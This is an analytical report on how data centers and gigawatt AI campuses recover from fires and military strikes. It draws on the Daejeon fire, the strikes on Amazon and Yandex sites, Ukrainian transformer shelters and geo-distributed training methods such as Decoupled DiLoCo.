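At about 8:20 p.m. on 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that ran 647 South Korean government systems. It started during work on lithium-ion batteries, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025). BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that police sent six batteries for forensic examination. FM advises owners to keep larger lithium-ion battery systems outside the main building.

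The fire directly damaged 96 systems, or 15 percent of the total. Staff shut down the other 551 to protect them, so all 647 stopped.

The government first expected to restore the 96 systems within two weeks by rebuilding them at another state data center, in Daegu, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire, All Core Systems Halted*. A day later it said that this could take up to a month, as Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reports. Progress on all the affected systems was slow:

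| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 73 of 647 | 11% |
| 2 October | 110 of 647 | 17% |
| 8 October | 167 of 647 | 26% |
| 23 October | 450 of 709 | 63% |

The last two counts come from Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025) and w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which uses a higher total.

Most of the systems still down on 8 October had not burned. Staff had shut down 551 systems, and even if all 167 restored systems were among them, more than two thirds of the 551 were still offline after 12 days. Dust removal caused part of the delay, and crews worked to finish the cleaning in one week instead of two. An AI campus might restart faster because its racks are nearly identical and run far fewer separate services.

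The fire also destroyed data that new hardware could not restore. Civil servants kept 858 terabytes of work files on an internal storage system called G-Drive, and officials judged the files virtually unrecoverable, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server for disaster recovery, and that none of the 96 that burned did.

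An AI company can protect its models far more easily than it can protect its racks. Besides the model's parameters, a checkpoint contains the optimizer states, which record how training has been adjusting them, and the settings of the random number generators, according to *MoFa* (2025). For a model with 2 trillion parameters, at an assumed 16 bytes each:

**2 trillion × 16 bytes = 32 terabytes**

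That is less than 4% of what G-Drive held, and a 100-gigabit link can send it to another site in about 43 minutes. A company that sends a copy every day would lose at most about a day of training if the campus burned down. It could then resume training on chips elsewhere, or keep offering the finished model from another data center. Without a copy, it could lose months of computing along with the hardware. Thieves could steal any extra copy, so the second site needs good security too.

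### Moving surviving chips

If a campus loses its substation or cooling plant but keeps its chips, the owner can move the racks to another building. Individual transformers and chillers can be moved too, but a substation also includes foundations, conductors and the power lines that end there, and a cooling plant depends on large pipes built for one site.

Moving a liquid-cooled rack takes more care than moving an ordinary server. Workers shut it down, drain the coolant, seal the connections, and label and remove the optical cables. The rack weighs well over a tonne, so they need a lifting device to move it. It also needs a shock-absorbing crate and a truck that keeps out moisture. At the new site, crews connect the rack to power and coolant, check for leaks, clean the ends of the fibres and test the GPUs before they join a cluster. If several crews could move 30 racks a day, moving a full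 gigawatt campus would take about four months. That is much less than the 32 months in the earlier transformer example, but moving the racks would be pointless if rented chillers could restore cooling in a few weeks.

Finding somewhere to put the racks is harder. The new hall needs about 200 kilowatts per rack, coolant at a suitable temperature, a strong enough floor and matching connectors. A gigawatt is about a sixteenth of the IT power at all the sites that Epoch AI tracks, so hardly any owner will have that much unused capacity.

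Smaller amounts of powered, cooled space are easier to find. Because new racks take 8 to 12 months to arrive, some halls may have power and cooling before they have chips, and an owner with several campuses could fill those halls with racks from the damaged campus. It could also remove the oldest chips at its other campuses and use their power for newer ones. Racks spread over distant sites would no longer work well as a single training cluster, because messages between them take too long, but they could still answer users' requests or train smaller models.

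## What strikes on data centers damaged and how long recovery took

Armed forces had attacked data centers at least 27 times by 17 October 2026, according to a conservative NBC News count cited in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), an article by CEOBS, a British charity that studies pollution caused by wars. None of the targets was a gigawatt AI campus. The two best-documented cases are the attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf and on three Russian sites owned by Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine and a large cloud business. In both cases, computers elsewhere took over, so most customers had working services again before the damaged sites were repaired.

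### Strikes from 2022 to December 2026

Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022, according to a Microsoft report that CEOBS cites. Microsoft said the government kept its services running by moving them to cloud data centers elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft sells cloud services and had an interest in that conclusion, but the later cases support it.

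Attacks on data centers became common only in 2026. Iran struck Amazon's Gulf sites on 1 March, at the start of its war with the United States and Israel. On 11 March a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The site held salary data.

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecoms from mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interpreted this as a search for other ways to win after setbacks on the battlefield (NV, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*, 2026). *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their connections and companies moved data abroad. Russia argued that Ukrainian military intelligence used one of the sites.

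Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes in Kyiv that had very different effects on customers. On 25 September Russian forces damaged a data center owned by the telecoms company Datagroup, which said that all its services continued from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova data center, which the company had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. Datagroup's backup sites clearly helped, but its data center may also have suffered less damage.

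Ukraine struck five Russian data centers in less than two weeks in October, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026). Three belonged to Yandex, one to Sberbank (Russia's largest bank), and one to the social media company VK. VK said its services were running normally. Sberbank's systems also kept working, but its site was still under construction.

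Vetokhin's *Восстановление после атак* (2026) reports that attacks on Russian sites continued into November. On 2 December, CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported a Russian strike on a data center in Dnipro, Ukraine. Russia said that Ukraine's armed forces used the site to process intelligence and satellite images. That account comes from one side in the war and gives no independent measure of the damage.

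CEOBS also mentions an attempted arson outside the war zones, at a data center in Vilnius on 18 October, reportedly on Russia's orders. The arsonists were probably targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, and the case shows little about how a data center recovers.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The strikes of 1 March hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon told its customers that the strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Some of the servers Amazon lost may therefore have been far from any explosion or fire.

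CSIS judged the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, affecting services from banking to consumer services. Limited damage could have caused such wide disruption if it stopped equipment that many customers shared, but it is unclear from Amazon's alert how many servers the strikes destroyed and how many they only cut off.

Further strikes followed, and the sites were still mostly offline after six months. In September Amazon told customers that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" hosted exclusively at two of the three facilities. It said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon has committed to replacing the damaged equipment.

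Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, and most regions into several zones with separate buildings and power. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can survive a fire or a power failure in one of them, but if strikes disable both, the customer needs a third copy somewhere else. Amazon's statement suggests that storing data far from the war protected it better than duplicating it within the Gulf did.

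Six months offline is a poor measure of how long the repairs would take in peacetime, because the outage reflects a business decision as well as an engineering problem. Given the lead times described earlier, an owner who had lost chillers or switchgear and had no spares would still have been waiting for replacements in September, even without further attacks. Amazon also had reasons to delay. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed, and war insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive. The UAE was reportedly reconsidering its plans for a very large AI campus. An owner in that position might sensibly leave a damaged hall empty for a while.

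### Yandex's three sites

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, between 8 and 11 October 2026. Yandex had about 64,000 cloud customers. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga lost several of its modules, the separate sections that make up the site.

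Yandex confirmed some of this. After the first strike, it suspended work at Sasovo and could not say whether the equipment there could be recovered, according to ServerNews' *Беспилотник атаковал ЦОД «Яндекса» в Рязанской области* (2026). ServerNews' *«Железное сердце Яндекса»* (2026) quotes Yandex's press service as saying that several modules in Kaluga were completely out of action. The evidence about Vladimir is less direct. Russia's agricultural regulator, a Yandex customer, blamed a power outage in the region when two of its systems went into emergency mode. Power may have failed first at Vladimir, but the regulator's statement does not show whether the fault was in the public grid or on the site.

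The strikes removed about 115 MW of capacity, according to Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026). Russian customers already wanted 150 to 200 MW more than data centers could offer. The loss increased this national shortage by more than half, so Yandex could not simply rent an equivalent amount of space.

#### Services came back in weeks

Yandex moved its most important systems to reserve sites it had already prepared, Russia's digital minister said, and the ministry helped it find more. It also arranged for three competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to quickly take over affected customers' services. VK's data center came under attack about a week later. Its services kept running, but the attack shows that in wartime a backup provider may face the same threat.

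Search, maps, taxis and email began to return within days, some with reduced functions. The cloud business took longer and was still in emergency mode on 12 October. Only part of its computing capacity was available, and there were limits on how much more customers could use. Some databases did not work properly. Users of the company's payment service could not transfer or withdraw money, and taxi drivers and couriers could not cash out their earnings.

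By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The company still had to withdraw its revenue forecast for the year, and it charged nothing for its cloud services until the end of the month.

Restoring access to stored files took longer than restoring services. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reports that on 19 November users of Yandex Disk, which stores personal files, could reach 99.55 percent of their data. Yandex said at the time that a file that would not open was not necessarily lost. By 2 December the accessible share had risen to 99.99 percent, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*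 (2026). Nearly all the data that users could not reach on 19 November had therefore survived.

Some business customers lost data permanently. Yandex said on 10 November that it could not restore 2.84 percent of the customer data in its cloud, because the strikes had critically damaged equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, more than 100 times what South Korea's civil servants lost in the Daejeon fire. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, but they previously had to turn backup on themselves. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex now turns it on by default for every new virtual machine.

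#### The buildings would take longer

These dates are for services and data and do not show that Sasovo or Vladimir was running again. Yandex said in the first days that it could not give a timetable for restoring its damaged infrastructure. Its November announcement was about spreading its computing across a growing number of new locations.

An unnamed source in the IT industry told Kommersant that equipment deliveries could take up to six months, which is the only published estimate for the equipment. Other market participants told the newspaper that buying servers in large numbers before the end of 2026 would be nearly impossible. Yandex would have to use several suppliers, some of them abroad, and compete with other Russian cloud companies for the same servers.

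Six months from mid-October is mid-April 2027. If installation, testing and the other work take another three months, as in the earlier examples, the sites would return to full capacity in about July. Yandex would have waited about nine months to recover the buildings, compared with three weeks for users to regain the main services. The estimate does not separate servers from power and cooling equipment, and a long wait for switchgear or a large transformer would delay full recovery further.

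### The supercomputers and the soot

Yandex kept three supercomputers at the sites that Ukraine attacked, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. The company uses them to train language models, so among recorded wartime targets, these sites held the equipment most like that of an AI campus.

On 15 October the science publication T-invariant reported that all three had probably suffered serious damage. Its article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), relies on interviews with four computing specialists. Yandex cools its halls with fans that draw in outside air, filter it and blow it across the racks. In a fire, the specialists argued, these fans could carry soot onto circuit boards that the flames never reached and short-circuit or corrode them. The damage would depend largely on the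 condition of the filters.

According to the article, cleaning would take several months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years because Russia has trouble buying them. The specialists thought liquid cooling would have given better protection. Yandex had begun introducing it only that summer, using extra racks that transfer heat from the liquid to the air of the hall, and the specialists doubted that the company had finished converting its sites.

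Yandex contradicted this account eleven days later, saying that the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all to new sites, where staff were setting them up (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026).

Soot from outside air could plausibly have ruined the three computers, but the available evidence doesn't show that it did. The specialists were reasoning from the design of the cooling system and did not claim to have inspected the racks, while Yandex's staff had access to the machines. Yandex's decision to move all three also suggests that it expected them to work. However, the company had an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors, and "not damaged" could cover a machine that needed light cleaning. The Council on Foreign Relations article, which predicted that losing hard-to-replace chips would set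 back Russian AI, appeared ten days before Yandex's statement.

The move shows that an owner can get AI hardware out of a damaged site within about two and a half weeks, but the amount of hardware was small. The three machines together perform about 50 quadrillion calculations a second. They use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that performs at most 19.5 trillion on the same measure, so they must contain at least 2,600 of these chips and probably fewer than 4,000. That is between 1 and 1.6 percent of the 256,000 GPUs in a gigawatt campus of Nvidia's newest racks. At an assumed 800 watts per chip, including its share of the server, the three machines would draw 2 to 3 MW, which many ordinary data centers could accommodate.

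The supercomputers also work independently of each other, according to a source close to the company cited by Forbes Russia. Yandex could therefore send each one wherever it found space. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026) describes them as still being deployed in late October, so it took more than two and a half weeks after the strike to get them working.

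### The cases compared

The letters in the table show where each piece of information comes from. O stands for the operator, P for press reports and outside estimates, U for an unnamed source and B for a belligerent.

| Case | Site size | Parts reported damaged | First cause of shutdown | Time offline | Permanent losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | No figure | Buildings, power supply, equipment damaged by water (O) | Physical damage or lost power, order unclear (O) | Mostly offline after six months (P) | Data held only at two of the sites (O) |
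| Yandex, three sites | Kaluga 63 MW, about 115 MW lost in total (P) | Several modules at Kaluga, unspecified equipment elsewhere (O) | Unclear, possibly power at Vladimir (P) | Key services back in three weeks (O), new equipment up to six months away (U) | 2.84% of cloud customers' data (O) |
| Datagroup, Kyiv | No figure | Unspecified (P) | Services did not stop (O) | None for services (O) | None reported |
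| Cosmonova, Kyiv | No figure | Unspecified (P) | Unclear | No figure | None reported |
| VK, near St Petersburg | No figure | Unspecified (P) | Services did not stop (O) | None for services (O) | None reported |
| Dnipro site | No figure | Strike claimed, no details (B) | Unclear | No figure | No figure |

Operators are the best source on their own equipment, but they prefer to talk about services, which recover before the equipment does. Armed forces usually want a strike to look effective and its target to look military. Neither has much reason to publish a list of broken transformers and chillers, which an engineer would need to explain why one site recovered faster than another.

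### How far the cases apply to a gigawatt campus

The most obvious difference between Yandex's data centers and a gigawatt campus is size. Kaluga, the largest of Yandex's data centers and one of the largest in Russia, is a 63 MW site, about a sixteenth of a gigawatt. Yandex had to move 115 MW of computing elsewhere, and it restored its main services in three weeks with prepared sites, government help and the cooperation of competitors. A company that lost a whole gigawatt campus would have to move almost nine times as much. It could keep its most valuable services running on a fraction of that, but few companies have enough spare capacity to replace all the lost computing.

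Recovery also depends on the kind of work the servers do. Email, maps and taxi bookings consist of many small jobs, which a company can divide among whatever servers it has left. Answering users' requests on an AI campus is similar, so Yandex's experience is a fair guide to how the owner of such a campus might respond. The owner could not spread a large training run over a dozen rented rooms in the same way.

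Permanent data loss was the best-confirmed harm in both main cases, but an AI company should be able to avoid it more easily. Amazon and Yandex held data for thousands of customers, some of whom had never made a second copy. A company that trains models has only a few very valuable files, and daily copies at a distant site would protect them.

Smoke would probably reach the electronics less easily in a modern liquid-cooled hall than in one that draws air from outdoors, but sprinkler water would still be a danger. Amazon's water damage is therefore more relevant to a new AI campus than the disputed soot in Russia.

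Russia has difficulty buying chips partly because of sanctions. An American owner would not face sanctions but would need far more chips, and of the newest kind. The wait is up to six months for Yandex's equipment and 8 to 12 months for a large order of new racks. These times are close enough to suggest that the two disadvantages roughly offset each other, but the Yandex figure is too uncertain for a finer comparison.

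The strikes provide little evidence about the parts that take longest to replace. Amazon reported disrupted power but did not list a large transformer among its losses, and Yandex's public statements did not mention one either. The strikes therefore neither confirm nor contradict the estimate that a campus would need 32 months to recover from the loss of an irreplaceable main transformer. The North Hyde fire and the repair of Ukraine's grid remain better evidence of how long such a recovery takes.

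Peacetime accidents do not show how the threat of another attack can delay repairs. The formula for recovery time assumes that crews can start work as soon as they have assessed the damage and received the parts. In a war, the owner may have to wait until the site is safe to enter, and may not want to install expensive equipment until the risk of losing it again has fallen.

When fighting keeps repair crews away from a campus, the added delay depends on which part the campus needs. Suppose crews are kept out for six months, although inspectors can enter briefly to assess the damage. If the campus needs a transformer that takes 29 months to arrive, the six months add nothing to the outage, provided the owner orders it at once. If it needs only rented chillers, which are available and which crews could otherwise have connected in a few weeks, the fighting extends the outage by nearly six months.

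## How layout, redundancy and protection change the damage

A campus owner can't speed up transformer production, but can decide in advance how much computing depends on any one transformer, yard or building. Spare units work well against ordinary breakdowns, but they help much less if they are kept where a single fire or strike could disable both the spare and the original.

### Spare units and independent failures

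Engineers use N for the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. An N+1 site has one more than it needs, and a 2N site has a complete second set.

A hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus needs four 250-megawatt transformers, and each is out of service 1 percent of the time. With only four, the campus is short of power whenever any of them is out, which happens 3.9 percent of the time. With a fifth, it is short only when two or more are out together. To find how often that happens, subtract the chance that all five work and the chance that exactly one is out:

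**1 − 0.99⁵ − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent**

One extra transformer therefore cuts the shortfall from two weeks a year to about nine hours. This assumes that the transformers fail independently. At North Hyde, however, one fire put all three out of service. Engineers call an event that disables several units at once a common-cause failure. If such events stop the whole yard 0.1 percent of the time, the N+1 campus is short of power about 0.2 percent of the time, twice the earlier figure.

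| Transformers | Hours short of full power a year, independent failures only | With common-cause events added |
|---|---|---|
| Four (N) | 345 | 354 |
| Five (N+1) | 9 | 17 |
| Eight, in four pairs (2N) | 4 | 12 |

Adding more transformers to the same yard can't bring total stoppage below about nine hours, because common-cause events stop all of them. Doubling all the equipment is also expensive. Based on Bernstein's percentages, generators, transformers, UPS equipment and cooling cost about $8.4 billion on a $44 billion campus. If that figure already includes one spare for every four units, a full second set would add about $5 billion, about as much as 250 days of stoppage would cost.

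Averages also don't show how long each outage lasts. A yard that is down 0.1 percent of the time might lose nine hours every year, which is a nuisance, or 32 months once in 2,700 years, which could ruin the owner. Peacetime failure rates can't be used to estimate how often an enemy will attack, or whether it will attack several units together.

### One yard or five blocks

If a single substation and cooling plant serve every hall of a gigawatt campus, losing either one shuts down all its computing. If the campus is instead divided into five 200-megawatt blocks, each with its own substation, cooling plant and halls, losing one of these facilities shuts down at most a fifth of the computing.

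Dividing the campus into five blocks doesn't reduce the average loss from accidents. If each location has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, the single yard has a 1 percent chance of losing everything, and the five blocks have about a 5 percent chance of losing a fifth, so the expected loss is 1 percent of output either way. Division does make losing everything far less likely, because that would take five separate accidents in one year, a chance of one in ten billion. Those odds don't apply in a war, when an enemy may attack several blocks on the same night.

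Blocks also make a stored spare more useful. The table assumes that only the main transformers need replacing, each block has one 200-megawatt transformer, and a new one takes 29 months to arrive. It also includes the three months of other work assumed in earlier examples.

| What the campus loses | Spare stored elsewhere | Full recovery | Computing lost, in months of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
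| The shared yard | None | Month 32 | 32 |
| The shared yard | One | Month 32 | 24.8 |
| One block of five | None | Month 32 | 6.4 |
| One block of five | One | Month 3 | 0.6 |

One spare restores full power to the divided campus but only a quarter of the power to the campus with a shared yard, where the rest of the site has no power until the factory delivers replacements.

A block with only one transformer stops whenever that transformer is out for maintenance. The owner could instead install three 100-megawatt units in each block, any two of which could carry the full load. The campus would then have 1,500 megawatts of transformer capacity, compared with 1,250 in the shared yard. Units of this size also avoid the longest factory queues.

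### What the design choices cost

Separate cooling plants need few extra chillers. A gigawatt campus with 190 large chillers can divide them into five blocks of 38. With one spare for every ten chillers, each block needs four spares, so the campus needs 20 instead of the 19 a shared plant would need. Each block also needs its own pumps and controls, which gives staff more equipment to maintain, but the owner can open each block as soon as it is ready.

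Sending electricity an extra kilometre takes less power than pumping cooling water the same distance. At 34,500 volts, a gigawatt needs about 34 cable circuits carrying 500 amperes each. If each conductor has a resistance of 0.03 ohms per kilometre, an extra kilometre wastes about 0.8 megawatts, less than a tenth of a percent. The main expense is buying and burying the cables. Cooling the same gigawatt with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 cubic metres a second. At a typical pressure loss, pumping that water an extra kilometre out and back uses about 6 megawatts and requires very large pipes. An owner who wants the blocks far apart therefore has good reason to put a cooling plant beside each one.

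Spacing blocks farther apart also requires more land. The original plan for the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus covered 26 square kilometres, or about 5 per gigawatt, which would leave room for five blocks roughly a kilometre apart. On a site half that size, the owner would have to put them closer together or build fewer.

Cross-connections are cables and switchgear that let one block supply another. In the design with three 100-megawatt transformers per block, the other four blocks have a combined 400 megawatts to spare. If one block lost its substation but its halls survived, the others could carry its whole load. The cables and switchgear must be large enough for that transfer, though they would sit unused most of the time. They can also let a fault spread between blocks, so operators would normally keep the connecting breakers open. Staff then need a way to close them quickly to avoid a delay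 like Heathrow's eleven hours.

An owner can protect neighbouring transformers from an oil fire with a wide gap or a fire-resistant wall. Walls take less land, so they suit small sites, but they must not block the air that cools the transformers. Duplicate units also need separate routes for their cables and controls, because one fire in a shared trench could disable both.

Stored spares are cheap compared with the outages they shorten. Three main transformers for one block would cost at most $21 million at the prices Ukraine's donors have paid. As in the earlier example, they would cut recovery from 32 months to 13. A stopped 200-megawatt block loses about $4 million a day, so recovering 19 months sooner would avoid $2.3 billion in losses. The spares pay for themselves if the chance of losing a block's transformers during the campus's life is more than about 1 percent. The owner should store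 them away from the equipment they would replace, perhaps in another block.

A large owner might also assemble some of its own replacement transformers. Capital's *Україна будує дві перші підземні підстанції для розподілу електроенергії* (2026) reports that a regional Ukrainian grid company has assembled more than 20 transformers from large components since August 2025 to speed up repairs after attacks.

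If every block uses identical parts, the same spare fits any of them. However, the owner can't tailor each block or buy whatever is cheapest that year, and may have to commit to one supplier. Identical machines can also fail together if they share a design defect or software fault. One compromise is to standardise voltages, dimensions and connections while buying from two manufacturers.

### Ukraine's transformer shelters

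Ukraine has the most experience of protecting grid equipment under attack. In 2023 it defined three levels of protection for its high-voltage substations, according to Business Censor's *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025):

- Level I uses sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with sand or stone) to stop fragments.
- Level II puts a concrete structure around a transformer to withstand attack drones.
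- Level III is a large permanent structure meant to withstand direct hits by individual missiles.

A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so planners reserved Levels II and III for the large transformers that are hardest to replace.

Level II protection has worked well. A Ukrainian parliamentary commission recorded only one case of a missile destroying a transformer inside a finished shelter. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level protection for energy facilities is 99% effective* (2025) counts one loss among 74 protected facilities and reports that some substations had withstood 13 to 15 direct hits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026), the energy minister told parliament in January 2026 that some shelters had survived up to 20 drone hits.

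The 99 percent figure is only the share of shelters that had not lost their transformer, and some of those shelters may never have been hit. The commission's detailed figures, as Business Censor reports them, also suggest that five of the 74 transformers were still being connected. The stronger evidence is that shelters survived repeated hits, while Ukraine lost several transformers at sites where the shelters were unfinished.

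Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias, or about $2.9 million, to shelter each transformer. A government agency paid 200 to 500 million hryvnias for the same kind of shelter, and the commission found its prices three to four times above market levels. IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* reports that Ukrenergo had spent about $300 million by the end of 2025 to cover more than half of its transformers, which is consistent with the lower price.

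Sheltering all 15 transformers on the five-block campus at $2.9 million each would cost about $43 million, or 0.1 percent of the cost of a $44 billion campus. Construction would cost more in most richer countries, but even at several times the price, the shelters would be a small part of the budget. They should be built at the same time as the substation. hromadske's *Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks* reports that adding them later requires switching equipment off, and a campus without spare transformers would lose computing capacity during the work.

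For Level III, the agency signed 22 contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias, an average of more than $100 million per substation. UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with Shaheds up to 20 times* describes these structures as covering 10,000 square metres, with many layers of concrete and new substations inside. Foreign donors wouldn't pay for an untested design, work stopped at most sites in 2024, and none was finished by October 2025.

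Ukraine has since tried putting substations underground. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reports that Ukrenergo has one in a concrete bunker and is building a second. IntelliNews puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars each. A regional grid company is building two more. Radio Svoboda's *Ключові для Запоріжжя підстанції будуть сховані під землею* reports the reason given by the regional governor at the time, which was that surface shelters can stop drones but Russia would then turn to heavier weapons.

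Officials disagree about how much of the grid has shelters. The energy minister said in January 2026 that virtually all substations had Level II protection. Texty's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) reports that Serhiy Nahornyak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said in November that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers were in concrete. The figures may differ partly because the minister counted substations and Nahornyak counted transformers, and a substation can have one sheltered transformer and two in the open.

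A grid with plenty of spare capacity doesn't necessarily need to shelter every transformer, but the sheltered ones have to be able to supply the places that need power. Ukrenergo's former head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, argued in late 2025 that the 70 or so sheltered transformers could supply nearly all of Ukraine's consumption, because the country has two to three times as much transformer capacity as it uses (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025)). Even so, an attack on 3 November 2026 left Kyiv and its surroundings with emergency power cuts for more than 24 hours, according to NV's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* (2026). A sheltered transformer in one region may not be able to supply another. On a campus with five blocks of three transformers each, sheltering two transformers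 in every block would protect the full load, but sheltering all three in only three of the blocks would not.

### The UAE's revised campus

The United Arab Emirates may become the first country to redesign a multi-gigawatt AI campus because of a war. In May 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). Officials began to review the plan after Iran's strikes on the Gulf. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 11 September, cites six people familiar with the project, four of whom said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

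The sources also described plans to build some facilities underground, possibly inside mountains for those holding the most sensitive data. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and air defences, which would add to the cost of the buildings. The $30 billion first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

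No final decision seems to have become public since then. On 27 October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described one planned campus, which at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

If the UAE built five separate 1-gigawatt sites, losing one would remove a fifth of the computing, the same share as losing one of the five blocks, but the sites could be far enough apart to use different substations and transmission lines. The country would have to build more grid connections and defend more places. Putting the halls underground would protect the chips, but a 1-gigawatt site would still need cooling towers or dry coolers on the surface to release its heat, so an attack on them could still stop the computing.

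### Splitting a training run between sites

Training a single large model across several sites is harder than dividing users' requests between them, because the chips constantly exchange results during training. *Agora* (2026) describes ordinary training as designed for delays of less than ten microseconds and connections of hundreds of gigabits per second. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so a signal between sites 100 kilometres apart takes at least 500 microseconds each way.

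Some methods divide the model's layers between sites, and each site passes its results to the next. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) finds that slow connections can make such training take up to 24 times as long. *CrossPipe* (2025) reduces the delay from these connections with better scheduling. *GeoPipe* (2025) tests a related approach on 64 processors in three data centers. Losing a site is still a serious problem, because its layers are missing until another site takes over.

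An alternative is to give every site a complete copy of the model and exchange results less often. Google researchers developed a method called DiLoCo for this. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, then calculates how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these changes:

**average change = sum of the changes at each site ÷ number of sites**

A second calculation uses the average to update the shared model, and every site continues from the updated model. In the original version, all the sites still have to wait for the slowest one.

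Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that wait. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, allows the others a short grace period, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the rest keep training, and the failed site later catches up by copying the current state from another site, as Meta's replicas do.

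The method needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters and each step takes 20 seconds. Ordinary training exchanges a 16-bit number for every parameter at each step, while the new method can exchange a 4-bit number once every 24 steps:

**ordinary: 2 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 20 seconds = 1,600 gigabits per second**

**decoupled: 2 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 480 seconds ≈ 17 gigabits per second**

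Real systems send somewhat more than this, but a single 100-gigabit link might be enough for the second method, while the first would need at least 16. Cutting the numbers from 4 bits to 2 doesn't work, because the model's error rose by 32 percent with 2 bits, compared with only 0.09 percent with 4.

Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can drop failed machines. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in independent groups scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for conventional training without failures. The everyday gain would be smaller on a real campus because the simulated chips were unusually unreliable. Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs,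 or one per GPU every 3.4 years. In an attack, the ability to keep training after losing a whole site matters more than the everyday gain.

The method would also help an owner use whatever computing was available after a strike. In one test, the researchers temporarily raised the number of groups from 4 to 16, which cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for the conventional method. In another, they combined two generations of Google's chips without losing quality. An owner could therefore add older or rented chips to a run instead of waiting for an identical replacement hall.

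The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the researchers used thousands of real chips, not millions. Splitting may work for leading models too, since Google trained Gemini 2.5 across connected data centers, according to *FoMoE* (2026). *FoMoE* also notes that mixture-of-experts models are harder to split. They send each piece of text to only a few specialised parts of the network, and the chips holding those parts normally need fast links between them. The paper reports a way to train such models across several data centers without losing quality.

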